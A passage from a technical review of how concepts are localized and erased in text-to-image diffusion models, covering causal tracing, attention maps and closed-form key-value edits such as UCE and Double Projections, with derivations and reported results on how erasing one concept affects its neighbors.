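In the text encoder, only the output of the first self-attention layer at the subject's last token, such as "Gogh" in "Van Gogh", passed the test for all four attributes. This fits how information spreads through the encoder. The noise enters at the subject, and later positions copy from it at every layer. If the subject's state is clean after the first self-attention layer, the remaining layers can spread clean information to the end marker and the padding. A repair at the fifth layer probably comes too late because those positions have already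 picked up the noise. The single site would then hold the concept before it spreads to other positions.

### An edit to one matrix

The team built an editing method, DiffQuickFix, on this finding. It changes only the output matrix W of the encoder's first self-attention layer. To remove Van Gogh's style, it makes the matrix produce for "Van Gogh" roughly what it used to produce for "painting". Let k be the vector that reaches the matrix from the original phrase, v the matrix's old output for the replacement phrase, and W′ the old matrix. The method minimizes

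Σ ‖W kᵢ − vᵢ‖² + λ ‖W − W′‖²

over all pairs i of original and replacement phrases. The second term, with strength λ, keeps the new matrix close to the old one. The solution is a closed-form edit:

W = (λW′ + Σ vᵢkᵢᵀ)(λI + Σ kᵢkᵢᵀ)⁻¹

The method edits a model in less than a second, about a thousand times faster than fine-tuning methods such as ESD. Removing 50 artists at once lowered the CLIP score between the images and the artists' names from 0.29 to 0.21. The method can also update facts. For prompts about the president of the United States, the match with Donald Trump fell from 0.28 to 0.23 and the match with Joe Biden rose from 0.22 to 0.29.

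The same edit did not remove the target at any of the encoder's other eleven self-attention layers. Tracing therefore found the right place to edit in this encoder, but it does not always do so. In language models, *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) found that once the choice of layer was known, tracing results explained at most an additional 3.2% of the variance in editing success.

To test whether removing one concept affected others, the team edited one of ten concepts at a time and generated the other nine. The CLIP scores hardly changed, and the model could still produce Monet's style after Van Gogh's was removed, but few of the ten concepts are closely related.

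The formula shows which neighbors are at risk. With a single pair, the matrix's output for any other input x changes by

(v − W′k) × (k · x) / (λ + k · k)

Suppose x comes from "donkey" and k from "horse", with equal lengths and a cosine of 0.8, and λ is small. Then the output for "donkey" moves by about 80% of the correction meant for "horse". Editing the layer that tracing identifies doesn't prevent this, because the spread depends on the angle between the two vectors. Monet's scores may have stayed stable because his vector was far enough from Van Gogh's or because the shift had little effect in later layers.

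Leakage is easier to demonstrate. After the edit, most paraphrases of Van Gogh's name no longer produced his style, but "Starry Night painting" still did. After the team mapped the Eiffel Tower to the Taj Mahal, prompts about the scenery of Paris still produced the Eiffel Tower. The team acknowledges that the edit does not remove the concept from the UNet.

### Newer models and a different test

A follow-up by Basu, Rezaei and colleagues (2024), *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, shows that these maps vary between models. Stable Diffusion 2.1 gave similar results to the earlier versions. In Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), only about 5% of the UNet's layers were causal, and in DeepFloyd IF, another image generator with a UNet, no layer was strongly causal. Neither model had the single causal state found in the text encoder of the earlier versions. SDXL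 combines two CLIP encoders, and DeepFloyd uses T5, in which each token attends to later tokens as well as earlier ones. The team concludes that the single state appears only when a model uses a single CLIP encoder and no other text encoder.

They therefore replaced tracing with LocoGen, which changes the prompt given to a few cross-attention layers. For "a house in the style of Van Gogh", a window of adjacent layers receives "a painting" instead, while all other layers receive the original prompt. LocoGen slides this window through the network to find where the style fades most, and also looks for the smallest window that works. The table shows where the best window starts. "Facts" here means who holds an office, such as the British monarch.

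| Model | Cross-attention layers | Window size | Style | Objects | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 16 | 2 | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 16 | 3 | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| SDXL | 70 | 3 to 5 | 45 | 15 | 45 |

Five people compared 132 pairs of images, made with and without the changed prompt, and rated the effect on a five-point scale. In 92.58% of ratings they saw some effect, meaning any score above the lowest. Scores of 4 or 5 were much less common for style (37.5%) than for objects (62.2%) or facts (86.7%), so the windows often weakened a style without removing it.

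The accompanying edit, LocoEdit, rewrites the key and value matrices in the chosen window. On 320 everyday prompts, the image-text match score fell from 30.04 to 29.99 after style edits and to 29.40 after object edits. The edits did little general damage, but this measurement again doesn't test the effect on closely related concepts.

DeepFloyd is the odd case. There the best window depended on the individual concept: it started at layer 12 for Van Gogh and layer 16 for Monet. This is the nearest any of these maps comes to giving two neighbors separate places. However, the window for the president of the United States also starts at layer 12, and LocoEdit failed on this model, producing images that made no sense. The team's explanation is that it changes the response to the subject's last token only, whereas T5 spreads the concept over many tokens. (*Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers*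 (2025) takes the search for layers to models without a UNet.)

### From "localized" to "separable"

*A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes restoring a component in a corrupted run, which tests whether it is sufficient for a result, from damaging it in a clean run, which tests whether it is necessary. Causal tracing tests sufficiency. When many UNet layers can each restore the dog alone, an editor who disables one has no reason to expect the dog to disappear.

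Even a layer that is sufficient and necessary for dogs might be just as necessary for wolves. Step three of the tracing method copies the layer's whole output, including the dog, the forest and the light, so the dog comes back whether it has its own direction in that output or is mixed with everything else. LocoGen has the same limitation, since it replaces everything that a window of layers reads. In its results for Stable Diffusion 1.5, the two layers that control Snoopy also control the face of the president.

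A test of separability would have to intervene on one concept inside a shared layer and then generate images of neighboring concepts. Nguyen, Phan and Doan did something close to this with individual weights in *Unveiling Concept Attribution in Diffusion Models* (2024). They estimated each weight's contribution to a concept in the UNet of Stable Diffusion 1.4 by multiplying the weight by the gradient of a measure of the concept's strength. They then set the 0.1% of weights with the highest estimates to zero, hypothesizing that this would remove the concept and leave others unaffected.

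Erasure worked well on the target classes. Recognition of the English springer spaniel fell from 93.8% to 1.4%, and all ten erased classes ended at 5% or below. But erasing a class also lowered accuracy on the other nine by 7 points on average, ranging from about 3 points after erasing golf balls to almost 14 after erasing garbage trucks. As in the ESD test, none of these classes are close neighbors. Among painters, removing Rembrandt could also affect Caravaggio, whose style is similar. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that some weights may contribute to many concepts.

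They also found weights that suppress a concept. Setting these to zero raised the recognition rate for cassette players, which the model draws badly, from 7.2% to 27.6%. A map that marks whole layers as causal cannot show that the same layer contains some weights that help produce a concept and others that suppress it.

### Lettering, and choices the prompt leaves open

Lettering provides the best evidence for specialized layers. In *Precise Parameter Localization for Textual Generation in Diffusion Models*, Staniszewski, Cywiński and colleagues (2025) generated an image from one prompt while copying in keys and values from another, one layer at a time. Three of SDXL's 70 cross-attention layers, and one of DeepFloyd's 22, determined which words appeared on a sign or a book cover. When the copied prompt also described a different scene, the words changed but the scene stayed. In SDXL, the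 image's match score was 0.724 for the original scene and 0.440 for the new one.

These layers separate lettering from the rest of the picture, but they don't separate one word from another, because the same three layers produce both "love" and "stop". To keep toxic words out of images, Staniszewski and colleagues therefore use a language model to find the toxic word in the prompt, then feed a harmless version to the lettering layers, which limits side effects on the rest of the picture.

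All of these experiments trace concepts named in the prompt. In *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?*, Zaleska, Popek and colleagues (2026) studied choices the prompt leaves open, such as the sex of the person in "a photo of a person". They generated images from such prompts, labeled them with a classifier and trained probes on each layer of Stable Diffusion 1.5. Probes on self-attention layers were more accurate than probes on cross-attention layers.

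Probes can pick up information that a network never uses, so the team also intervened by pushing the activations along the direction each probe had found. The aim was to make the model draw each group equally often. The table shows the distance from equal shares, so lower is better.

| | Original model | Steering after cross-attention | Steering after self-attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.564 | 0.365 | 0.085 |
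| Age | 0.752 | 0.612 | 0.273 |
| Race | 0.558 | 0.428 | 0.298 |

Self-attention was clearly the better place to steer. When the layers were fine-tuned instead, self-attention was better only for gender, so the best site depends on the kind of edit as well as the concept.

This result matters for leakage because, when a prompt about Paris never names the Eiffel Tower, the UNet's self-attention layers may still introduce the tower, and an edit to the response to "Eiffel Tower" has no direct effect there. But different attributes can share a self-attention layer. Zaleska and colleagues selected two to four layers for each attribute, and they selected the middle-block layer for gender, age and race alike. They steered the three attributes along different directions in the same activations, so any separation between the attributes has to lie in those directions. Their fairness scores measure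 one attribute at a time, so they don't show whether steering gender also changes age.

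## Attention maps: do words keep to their own image regions?

Causal tracing locates a concept in the network's layers, while an attention map locates it in the image. The map offers another way to limit the damage of an edit, by changing only the part of the image where the horse is and leaving the field alone. This works only if the map for "horse" covers the horse and little else. Hertz and colleagues' map of a bear in Imagen met this condition, but it was only an illustration. *What the DAAM* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) tested the idea systematically on Stable Diffusion 2.0.

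### From attention weights to a map of one word

The UNet produces thousands of attention maps for a single word. Each cross-attention layer runs several attention calculations in parallel, called heads, and each head has its own matrices for queries, keys and values. All of them run again at every denoising step. The maps also differ in resolution, because the UNet shrinks and re-expands its grid. DAAM (diffusion attentive attribution maps) combines them in three steps:

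1. Enlarge every map to the size of the image by smooth interpolation.
2. Add them up over all heads, layers and steps. The sum D(x, y) is a heat map for the word.
3. To get a region with a sharp border, keep the pixels where D(x, y) ≥ τ × (the largest value of D). A cutoff τ of 0.4 worked best.

The cutoff depends on the word's own peak attention, so a comma that gets little attention anywhere can still have as large a region as a noun.

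Tang and colleagues tested how well the regions fit the objects, using 100 images generated from ordinary photo captions and 100 from captions with the nouns shuffled, which gave unlikely scenes. Annotators outlined each noun's object by hand. The score is intersection over union (IoU), the area that two regions share divided by the area that at least one of them covers. For 80 common object types, DAAM scored between 57.9% and 64.8%, depending on the cutoff and the set of captions. Marking the whole image as the object would score about 20%, and CLIPSeg, a model trained to segment images from text, scored 75% to 79%. Two regions of equal size with an IoU of 65% each cover 79% of the other, so the maps show where the object is but match its outline only loosely.

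A word like "running" has no single correct outline, so for other kinds of words the team asked people to rate the maps from "bad" to "excellent". Average scores ranged from 3.4 to 4.2 out of 5, with nouns, verbs and adjectives near "good" and numerals and adverbs closer to "fair". These ratings are weaker evidence than the outlines, because a rater who accepts a map of the runner's legs for "running" might also have accepted one of the whole runner.

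### Two nouns from one category

Good maps for single objects don't show what happens when two similar objects appear in one prompt. Tang and colleagues wrote 1,000 prompts of the form "a giraffe and a zebra", using 28 everyday objects. In about half, the two nouns belonged to the same category, such as wild animals or cutlery. Three annotators identified the objects in each image.

| | Same category | Different categories |
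|---|---|---|
| Overlap of the two words' maps (IoU) | 46.7% | 22.9% |
| Images that contain both objects | 52% | 61% |

Two equal regions with an IoU of 46.7% share 64% of their area, and at 22.9% they share 37%. Both objects also appeared less often when overlap was higher. Depending on whether the nouns shared a category, both appeared in 71.7% to 77.5% of images where the IoU was 40% or less, and in 9.8% to 36% where it was 60% or more.

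The overlap could be a result of the failure rather than its cause. If the model draws only one animal for "giraffe" and "zebra", the maps for both words will fall on that animal and coincide. This can't fully explain the overlap, because nouns from the same category overlapped more even in the correct images. But the model also failed on 39% of the prompts with unrelated nouns, so much of its failure to draw two objects has nothing to do with similarity.

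Intervening on attention gives better evidence about cause. In *SPDiffusion*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) prompted SDXL for a mouse and a bear playing chess. Both animals' regions attended to the token "mouse", and the bear had mouse-like ears. They then blocked each animal's region from attending to the other animal's tokens by setting those attention scores to minus infinity before the softmax, and the bear had its own ears. When they swapped which tokens each region could attend to, the animals swapped places.

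On 100 prompts that each described two clothed animals, this raised the average match between image and prompt from 66 to 77 out of 100, as scored by a vision-language model. The cross-attention maps alone were too fragmented to supply the regions, and regions taken directly from them scored 70 at most. Zhang and colleagues instead used only the strongest points of each map and found the rest of the animal through self-attention.

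Some overlap is harmless. A hat should overlap with the person wearing it, so *CoBind* (2026), a method for prompts with several objects, pushes maps apart only for pairs that belong in different places. Overlap can also shrink during denoising. In an example from *Data-Driven Loss Functions for Inference-Time Optimization in Text-to-Image* (2025), the maps for "corgi" and "teapot" were diffuse and overlapping at first but separated later. DAAM adds up the maps from all steps, so its totals include this early overlap even when the finished objects are well apart.

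### Newer models

Tang and colleagues' figures are for a 2022 model. *ConceptAttention* (Helbling, Meral and colleagues, 2025) retested DAAM on real photographs and compared it with maps from FLUX, a newer generator that uses a transformer instead of a UNet. The table gives IoU in percent for two photo collections, one per column.

| Method | Model | One main object | Several classes of object |
|---|---|---|---|
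| DAAM | Stable Diffusion 2 | 47.6 | not tested |
| DAAM | SDXL | 64.6 | 11.0 |
| Cross-attention maps | FLUX | 59.9 | 27.0 |
| ConceptAttention | FLUX | 71.0 | 51.4 |

DAAM separates one object from its background fairly well, but it did badly when it had to assign each patch of a photograph to one of several classes. Part of the reason may be that attention scores differ in scale from word to word. Each patch went to the word with the highest score, so a word with strong attention everywhere can be assigned patches that belong to another word, even if both maps have the right shape. Still, an erasure method needs this kind of assignment to change a horse without changing the donkey beside it.

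ConceptAttention does better by running extra words alongside the prompt. These words take in information from the image but cannot influence it. The method compares them with the image patches using the outputs of the attention layers instead of the attention weights. On the photographs with one main object, the value vectors alone scored only 29.7. FLUX evidently holds usable information about where things are, and that information is clearer in the layers' outputs than in the raw attention weights.

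Newer models still confuse similar subjects. *FOCUS* (Bill, Simsar and Hofmann, 2025) tested Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1 on 150 prompts with two to four subjects each. Half of the prompts combined similar subjects, such as a black bear and a brown bear. During generation, its method penalizes overlap between different subjects' maps and disagreement among the maps of one subject. Separating the maps this way helped modestly. Fifty people compared pairs of images from the original models, this method and three older ones. They preferred the new method's images in 58% of its comparisons on Stable Diffusion 3.5 and 54% on FLUX, while the original models won 45% and 46% of theirs. CLIP's score for how well the images match the prompt hardly changed, rising from 0.347 to 0.348 on Stable Diffusion 3.5 and staying at 0.345 on FLUX.

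### Heads that specialize in a category

DAAM adds all the heads together, so it can't show whether different heads respond to different concepts. In *Cross-Attention Head Position Patterns Can Align with Human Visual Concepts*, Park, Ko and colleagues (2024) examined the 128 cross-attention heads of Stable Diffusion 1.4 one by one. They chose 34 broad categories, such as Color, Material and Animals, and listed ten words for each. While the model generated 2,100 images, they checked which category's word received the most attention from the image at each head and step, and gave that category a point for that head.

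They then tested the ranking by changing the attention maps. For a prompt about a copper object, they multiplied the maps of the prompt's words by −2, one head after another. The copper disappeared after 11 heads when they started with those that had the most points for Material, and after 71 when they started from the other end of the ranking. To measure the effect across many images, they calculated the area between the CLIP score curves for the two orders. This area averaged 10.1 over six categories, compared with 0.6 for heads in random order. In a similar test on SDXL, which has about 1,300 heads, a sofa disappeared after 211 heads in one order and 711 in the other.

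This is good evidence that some heads matter more than others for a category. Strengthening the heads for Color and weakening those for Plants made the model treat "lavender" as a color. Across ten ambiguous prompts, misinterpretations fell from 63.0% to 15.9%. But "horse" and "cow" are both on the list of words for Animals, so a point for either counts towards the same category. Heads found this way therefore provide no way to separate a horse from a cow, though they may help separate a horse from its color.

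*What Concepts Lie Within?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how strongly the image attends to an object's word at each of FLUX's 1,368 attention heads, using 1,500 prompts for 100 ImageNet classes. The top 5% of heads accounted for 78.2% of the total. Matching each pattern across all heads to its nearest neighbor among labeled examples identified the correct class 98.7% of the time.

That figure concerns only detection and discrimination, so it is weaker evidence for separate concepts than it sounds. Each head computes its weights from the word's own key, so different words should leave different patterns whether or not their concepts are separate. Two classes could also rely on the same few heads to different degrees. In one example, blocking the word "nude" in the most sensitive 5% of heads removed the nudity, whereas blocking it in the least sensitive 99% left the image unsafe.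 A test of separability would be to block one object's heads and then prompt the model for a similar object.

### Sharing a region and sharing content

An attention map shows the weights that a token receives but not its value, which is what the token contributes. Two words overlap in space when both have large weights at the same positions, and they overlap in content when their values are similar. Either kind of overlap can occur without the other. "Rusty" and "shovel" should share a region, because the rust is on the shovel, but they contribute different things to it. A horse and a donkey standing side by side may have separate maps but very similar values. An edit that removes the horse's direction from the values everywhere will then damage the donkey too.

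Tang and colleagues found that in ordinary captions, an adjective's region covered 78% of its noun's region, but the noun's region covered only 62% of the adjective's, so adjectives' regions extend well beyond the things they describe. For "a rusty shovel sitting in a clean shed", the map for "rusty" spread across the picture, and the shed did not look clean. The team then replaced "rusty" with "metallic" and then "wooden", reusing the first prompt's attention maps to keep the layout fixed. The shed turned gray and then wooden along with the shovel.

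Since the maps stayed the same, the change must have come from the values. The adjective's map extends over the shed, so the new adjective may have affected the shed's pixels directly. But "shed" also comes after "wooden" in the prompt, so the causal text encoder may have copied some of the meaning of "wooden" into the embedding of "shed". In that case, even a map for "wooden" that excluded the shed would not have prevented the change. The experiment cannot distinguish between these two explanations, and it rests on a few selected prompts. As Tang and colleagues point out, the effect is not always unwanted, because rusty shovels tend to be found in rusty places.

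A diffuse attention map seems to be a warning sign. *Diffusion Probe* (2026) reports that an attribute's map becomes noticeably diffuse when the attribute ends up on the wrong object, and *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2025) finds scattered attention where an erasure has failed.

### Erasing inside a mask

Localized erasure changes the image only within a mask of the region where the target appears. GLoCE, a method from 2025, adds a small correction to the image activations, with a gate meant to open only for the target. Shi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, argue that this approach determines where to erase but not which concepts to preserve. When they erased one dog breed with GLoCE, images of other breeds also got worse.

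For example, suppose a method decides which tokens to suppress by measuring how much of each embedding lies along the horse's direction. The horse and donkey vectors from earlier have a cosine of 0.8, so "horse" scores 1 and "donkey" scores 0.8. With any cutoff below 0.8, the method will use the attention map to find and erase the donkey even when the prompt asks only for a donkey, and a more accurate map would not prevent this.

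Shi and colleagues' own method, NLCE, therefore edits content first and uses the mask afterwards. It works on Stable Diffusion 1.4 without any training:

1. It collects neighbors of the target from a large pool, such as Wikipedia titles, and keeps those that are concrete, well known and visually similar. It then changes the key and value matrices to weaken the target's directions and put back the part that points along the neighbors' directions.
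2. It runs the UNet once as a trial and adds up the attention maps of all tokens that still contain much of the target. This gives a number G for each image position. In a second run, it multiplies those tokens' attention weights by 1 − G.
3. Where G is above a cutoff, it sets the image activations to zero.

In the two-dimensional example, with donkey as the only neighbor and both settings at full strength, the first step turns the donkey's vector by 26 degrees, compared with 53 for plain subtraction. The horse's vector becomes a weaker version of the donkey's. The second step acts mostly where attention is strong. For a single token, a weight of 0.7 on the animal drops to 0.21, while a weight of 0.05 on the field hardly changes.

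Shi and colleagues erased single flower types and dog breeds, then used a classifier to check the remaining classes. The table shows the percentage of images that the classifier recognized as the class in the prompt, first for the erased class and then for the others, with the original model set to 100 on both.

| Erased class | GLoCE: erased / others | NLCE: erased / others |
|---|---|---|
| Alpine sea holly | 32 / 78.9 | 0 / 82.1 |
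| Camellia | 92 / 78.6 | 12 / 84.2 |
| Chesapeake Bay retriever | 84 / 74.5 | 16 / 79.1 |
| Bluetick (a hound) | 28 / 73.6 | 0 / 75.9 |

GLoCE often failed to remove the target and still lost a fifth to a quarter of the other classes, which supports the argument that a mask is not enough. NLCE did better on both counts in all four cases, but it still lost between 16% and 24% of the other classes, even though it was designed to protect neighbors. For the bluetick, NLCE had only a small advantage over RECE, a closed-form edit of the cross-attention weights that uses no mask. RECE also removed the breed completely and kept 73.3% of the other classes.

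Masks are much more useful when the target and its neighbor appear in the same picture. Shi and colleagues also tested pairs of celebrities with prompts of the form "an image of [target] and [retained]". After erasing one of three celebrities, GLoCE kept the other person recognizable in about 95% of images and NLCE in 93% to 97%, and both removed the target almost completely. ESD, which has no mask, kept the other person recognizable in only 15% to 39% of images when the weights outside cross-attention were tuned. Two people in a photo usually occupy different regions, so a masked edit can spare one even if the model represents their faces similarly.

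When NLCE erased ten dog breeds at once, it surprisingly kept 91.9% of the remaining breeds, more than after erasing a single breed, although the erased breeds were still recognizable in 26.8% of images. This is probably because NLCE's version for multiple targets, like Semantic Surgery, first checks the prompt for erased concepts and applies only the matching edits, so it may make no edits for most prompts about other breeds.

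## Editing keys and values: how a change for one concept reaches another

LocoEdit and NLCE both rewrite the matrices that turn token embeddings into keys and values, as do many other erasure methods. A common starting point is Unified Concept Editing (UCE), which Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*. UCE computes its edit from a formula in under a minute. We can also use the formula to calculate how far an edit to "horse" will move "donkey".

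### Deriving the edit

Let W₀ be one of the key or value matrices before the edit, and c the embedding of "horse". The editor chooses a replacement output v\*, which is W₀'s old output for some other phrase. UCE uses "art" for an artist's name and the empty prompt for nudity. Let p be the embedding of a concept to keep, such as "donkey". The new matrix W minimizes

‖Wc − v\*‖² + ‖(W − W₀)p‖² + λ‖W − W₀‖²

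The first term pulls the output for "horse" towards the replacement, the second holds the output for "donkey" in place, and the third penalizes any change to the matrix. UCE's original objective has only the first two terms, summed over a list of targets and a list of kept concepts. The third term comes from an older method, TIME. *Empty SPACE* (2026) includes it in UCE's objective because it guarantees that the inverse in the solution exists.

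Write Δ for the change W − W₀, and r for v\* − W₀c, the change that the editor wants in the output for "horse". The objective becomes

‖Δc − r‖² + ‖Δp‖² + λ‖Δ‖²

Setting its derivative to zero gives

(Δc − r)cᵀ + Δppᵀ + λΔ = 0

and collecting the terms in Δ gives

Δ = r cᵀN⁻¹, where N = ccᵀ + ppᵀ + λI

The output for any embedding x therefore changes by

Δx = r × (cᵀN⁻¹x)

The part in brackets is a single number, so every concept moves in the same direction r and only the distance differs. If the number for "donkey" is 0.5, the output for "donkey" gets half of the change meant for "horse".

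### A worked example

Suppose horse is (1, 0) and donkey is (0.8, 0.6), as in the earlier projection example, and λ is 0.1. If the editor does not list donkey as a kept concept, the edit has the same form as DiffQuickFix's. It applies 1/1.1 ≈ 0.91 of the intended change to horse and 0.8/1.1 ≈ 0.73 of it to donkey.

If the editor lists donkey as a concept to preserve, cᵀN⁻¹ becomes (0.81, −0.84). Horse now receives 0.81 of the intended change and donkey only 0.14, so the edit is slightly weaker but much more selective.

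Zebra, at (0.8, −0.6), is as close to horse as donkey is. The table shows how far each concept moves, as a share of the change intended for horse.

| Kept concepts on the list | Horse | Donkey | Zebra |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Donkey | 0.81 | 0.14 | 1.15 |
| Donkey and zebra | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.34 |

Protecting donkey makes the edit change zebra more than it did before, and more than it changes horse itself. To spare donkey, the edit has to act on what distinguishes horse from donkey, and zebra has even more of that than horse does. Protecting both donkey and zebra limits the damage but halves the effect on horse.

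The two-dimensional example exaggerates the problem. In more dimensions, a third neighbor, plausibly mule, might have a cosine of 0.8 with both horse and donkey. With only donkey on the list, it would move by 0.42, so its resemblance to donkey would give it some protection. But an unlisted neighbor gets such protection only by chance. The general penalty λ does not help, because it restrains all directions equally. Without a list, raising λ from 0.1 to 1 reduces the shifts to 0.50 for horse and 0.40 for donkey, so donkey still moves 80% as far as horse.

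### What happens to concepts off the list

In UCE's first test of unlisted concepts, Gandikota and colleagues erased the same ten ImageNet classes as in the ESD test, one at a time and without listing any concepts to keep. Recognition of the erased class fell from 78.2% to 2.6% on average, while recognition of the other nine rose slightly, from 78.2% to 79.8%. The test leaves out the concepts most at risk, because none of these classes are close neighbors.

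They also took 1,000 artists, erased some, and listed the rest as concepts to keep. They then checked the edited models on ordinary photo captions, which were not on the list.

| Artists erased | Match between image and caption | Fréchet distance (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31.32 | 14.49 |
| 1 | 31.35 | 14.37 |
| 100 | 30.08 | 15.09 |
| 500 | 21.06 | 72.40 |
| 1,000 | 16.79 | 85.48 |

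The model still works after 100 artists are erased, but it fails somewhere between 100 and 500. Gandikota and colleagues suggest that a model needs a critical mass of artists to generate images well. The formula suggests a simpler explanation. An embedding has 768 dimensions, and 500 artists' names can cover up to 500 of them, so an ordinary caption will almost certainly have a large component along directions that the edit changes.

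### Double Projections: forbidding any change to the list

Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections*, prove that UCE can damage even the concepts on its list. Their theorem covers one target c and one listed concept p. If

cᵀN⁻¹p ≥ κ × cᵀN⁻¹c

for some positive κ, then the output for p moves at least κ times as far as the output for c. This follows directly from the formula for Δx, since both outputs move along r. In the example, κ is 0.14/0.81, or about 0.17, when donkey is on the list.

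The theorem does not apply if λ is zero and the listed embeddings are linearly independent, because UCE then leaves every kept concept unchanged. A practical edit rarely meets both conditions. If λ is zero, N has an inverse only if the embeddings on the two lists span all 768 dimensions, and lists long enough to do that will usually contain embeddings that are linear combinations of others.

Their remedy is to make preservation a strict condition. The change Δ must give exactly zero for every kept embedding. Let c⊥ be the part of the target's embedding at right angles to all kept embeddings. The smallest change that meets the condition and still moves the target all the way is

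Δ = r c⊥ᵀ / ‖c⊥‖²

This is the second of the two projections in the title. The first determines the replacement by projecting the target's embedding onto the space spanned by a few safe concepts, which keeps the intended change r small.

In the example, with donkey as the only kept concept, horse now makes the full change and donkey does not move. Zebra, which is still not on the list, moves by 1.6 times the intended change. The matrix change also gets larger as the kept concept gets closer to the target. Relative to r, its size is 0.91 for UCE without a list, 1.17 for UCE with donkey listed, and 1.67 for Double Projections. The last figure would rise to 3.2 if the cosine between donkey and horse were 0.95.

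Zhang and colleagues compared the two methods in Stable Diffusion 1.4 on ten objects and five painters' styles, and in FLUX on the same objects. The table gives averages. "Loss" is the drop in recognition of the other objects or styles, in percentage points.

| Test | Target before | Target after: UCE | Target after: Double Projections | Loss: UCE | Loss: Double Projections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
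| Objects, Stable Diffusion | 85.9% | 7.8% | 0.8% | 6.7 | 2.4 |
| Styles, Stable Diffusion | 79.5% | 14.5% | 11.7% | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| Objects, FLUX | 90.6% | 23.9% | 1.0% | 2.2 | 0.6 |

(The paper's text gives UCE's loss on FLUX as 23.9%, but in its table that number is the accuracy on the erased classes.)

Double Projections did better in every row, but part of its lead on objects comes from UCE editing only the last token of a name, not from geometry. For "golf ball", UCE changed the output for "ball" but not for "golf", and 56% of Stable Diffusion's images for "golf ball" still showed golf balls after the edit.

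The loss of 2.4 points on the other nine objects should in theory have been zero, because those objects were on the kept list. Zhang and colleagues attribute it to positional embeddings, vectors that encode a word's position in the prompt. The edit protects a word's embedding c, but the model uses c + q, where q depends on the position, and Δq is not zero. They add that the text encoder's self-attention mixes each word with the words before it.

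The mixing is probably the more general problem. It gives "donkey" a different embedding in nearly every prompt, and a list that contains one of these embeddings protects the others only approximately. In FLUX, Zhang and colleagues edited the embedding layer, before the model adds position information, and the loss fell to 0.6 points. This fits their explanation, although FLUX also differs from Stable Diffusion in many other ways.

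### Can any linear edit protect everything else?

Double Projections protects a list of concepts, but users can prompt a model for concepts that aren't on the list. *Concept Pinpoint Eraser for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Residual Attention Gate* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2025) argues that linear edits to keys and values may be unable to protect a wide range of concepts.

The argument has two steps. First, the change in a cross-attention layer's output for a prompt with embeddings E has an upper bound that grows with ‖ΔE‖, for both the key matrix and the value matrix. A good edit should therefore make ‖ΔE‖ large for the target and small for everything else. Second, they model the embeddings of all remaining concepts as a set of clusters. Cluster r has weight πᵣ, center μᵣ, and the same spread σᵣ in every direction. The average squared change is then

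Σ πᵣσᵣ² × ‖Δ‖² + Σ πᵣ‖Δμᵣ‖²

A kept list can reduce the second sum to zero by making Δ vanish at the cluster centers. The first sum depends only on the size of Δ and the spread of the clusters, so it stays above zero as long as the edit changes anything. In the horse example, Double Projections protects donkey perfectly, but its ‖Δ‖² is more than three times as large as for UCE without a list, which increases the expected damage to concepts scattered around the other centers.

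The result is weaker than an impossibility proof, because a high upper bound allows damage without implying it. It also depends heavily on the assumption that embeddings spread equally in every direction, whereas real embeddings may vary very little along the one direction an edit responds to. The paper's own wording, "may not preserve", is about as strong a claim as the theorems support.

Their method, Concept Pinpoint Eraser (CPE), adds a nonlinear gate to the edit:

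new output = W₀E + D E f(E)

The matrix D contains the change, and the gate f(E) determines how much of it each token receives. An ideal gate would be 1 for prompts with the target and 0 for all others, which would make the damage zero. Lee and colleagues consider this infeasible and train an approximation. Their gate first applies attention across the tokens of the prompt, so that it can open for "Bill Clinton" and stay closed for "Bill Murray", and then computes a value between 0 and 1 for each token. Training penalizes any change to a set of similar concepts, called anchors. It also searches for altered embeddings that bring the target back and trains the gate to catch them, since the gate might otherwise learn to respond only to the exact phrases used in training.

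Lee and colleagues erased 50 celebrities from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and tested four kinds of remaining concept. The MACE method combines a closed-form edit with a small trained module for each target.

| | Original | UCE | MACE | CPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 erased celebrities, recognized | 91.4% | 0.1% | 3.3% | 0.4% |
| 100 other celebrities, recognized | 90.9% | 34.4% | 84.6% | 88.3% |
| 100 artists' styles, match with prompt | 28.96 | 20.41 | 27.25 | 29.01 |
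| 64 characters, match with prompt | 29.14 | 19.53 | 27.47 | 29.27 |
| Ordinary captions, match with prompt | 31.34 | 20.13 | 30.38 | 31.29 |

Lee and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment, erasing 100 artists' styles and checking the effect on celebrities. A face detector recognized the 100 celebrities in 3.7% of images under UCE, 10.8% under MACE and 89.8% under CPE. MACE had hardly affected other artists' styles, with a match of 28.58 against 28.96 for the original model. Erasure can therefore damage distant concepts more than close ones. Lee and colleagues attribute a similar but milder pattern in the celebrity-erasure test to MACE's kept list, which covered celebrities and ordinary captions but not the other kinds of concept.

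The figures for UCE need some caution. Gandikota and colleagues reported a caption match of 30.08 after erasing 100 artists, but Lee and colleagues measured 19.17 for the same method and number of artists. The original model scores almost the same in both papers, so the metric does not explain the gap. Most likely, the two papers used different lists of concepts to preserve or weighted the terms of the objective differently.

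The two papers' findings are more consistent on what a list does than on how well UCE works. CPE's ablations help separate the role of the list from that of the gate. The table again shows results after erasing 50 celebrities.

| Version of CPE | Erased celebrities | Other celebrities | Styles, match with prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.4% | 88.3% | 29.01 |
| Without the gate | 9.8% | 84.0% | 25.64 |
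| Without the penalty on anchors | 0.1% | 72.5% | 28.12 |

The gate mainly protects distant concepts, such as painters' styles. The anchors matter more for close concepts, because without them the gate opens too often for other celebrities. So even a nonlinear edit needs examples of the nearby concepts it should leave unchanged.

The gate also doesn't fully prevent the model from generating the erased concept. In a test with prompts optimized to restore nudity, one attack succeeded in 30% of cases against CPE and 80% against UCE.

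### Do concepts have their own channels from text to image?

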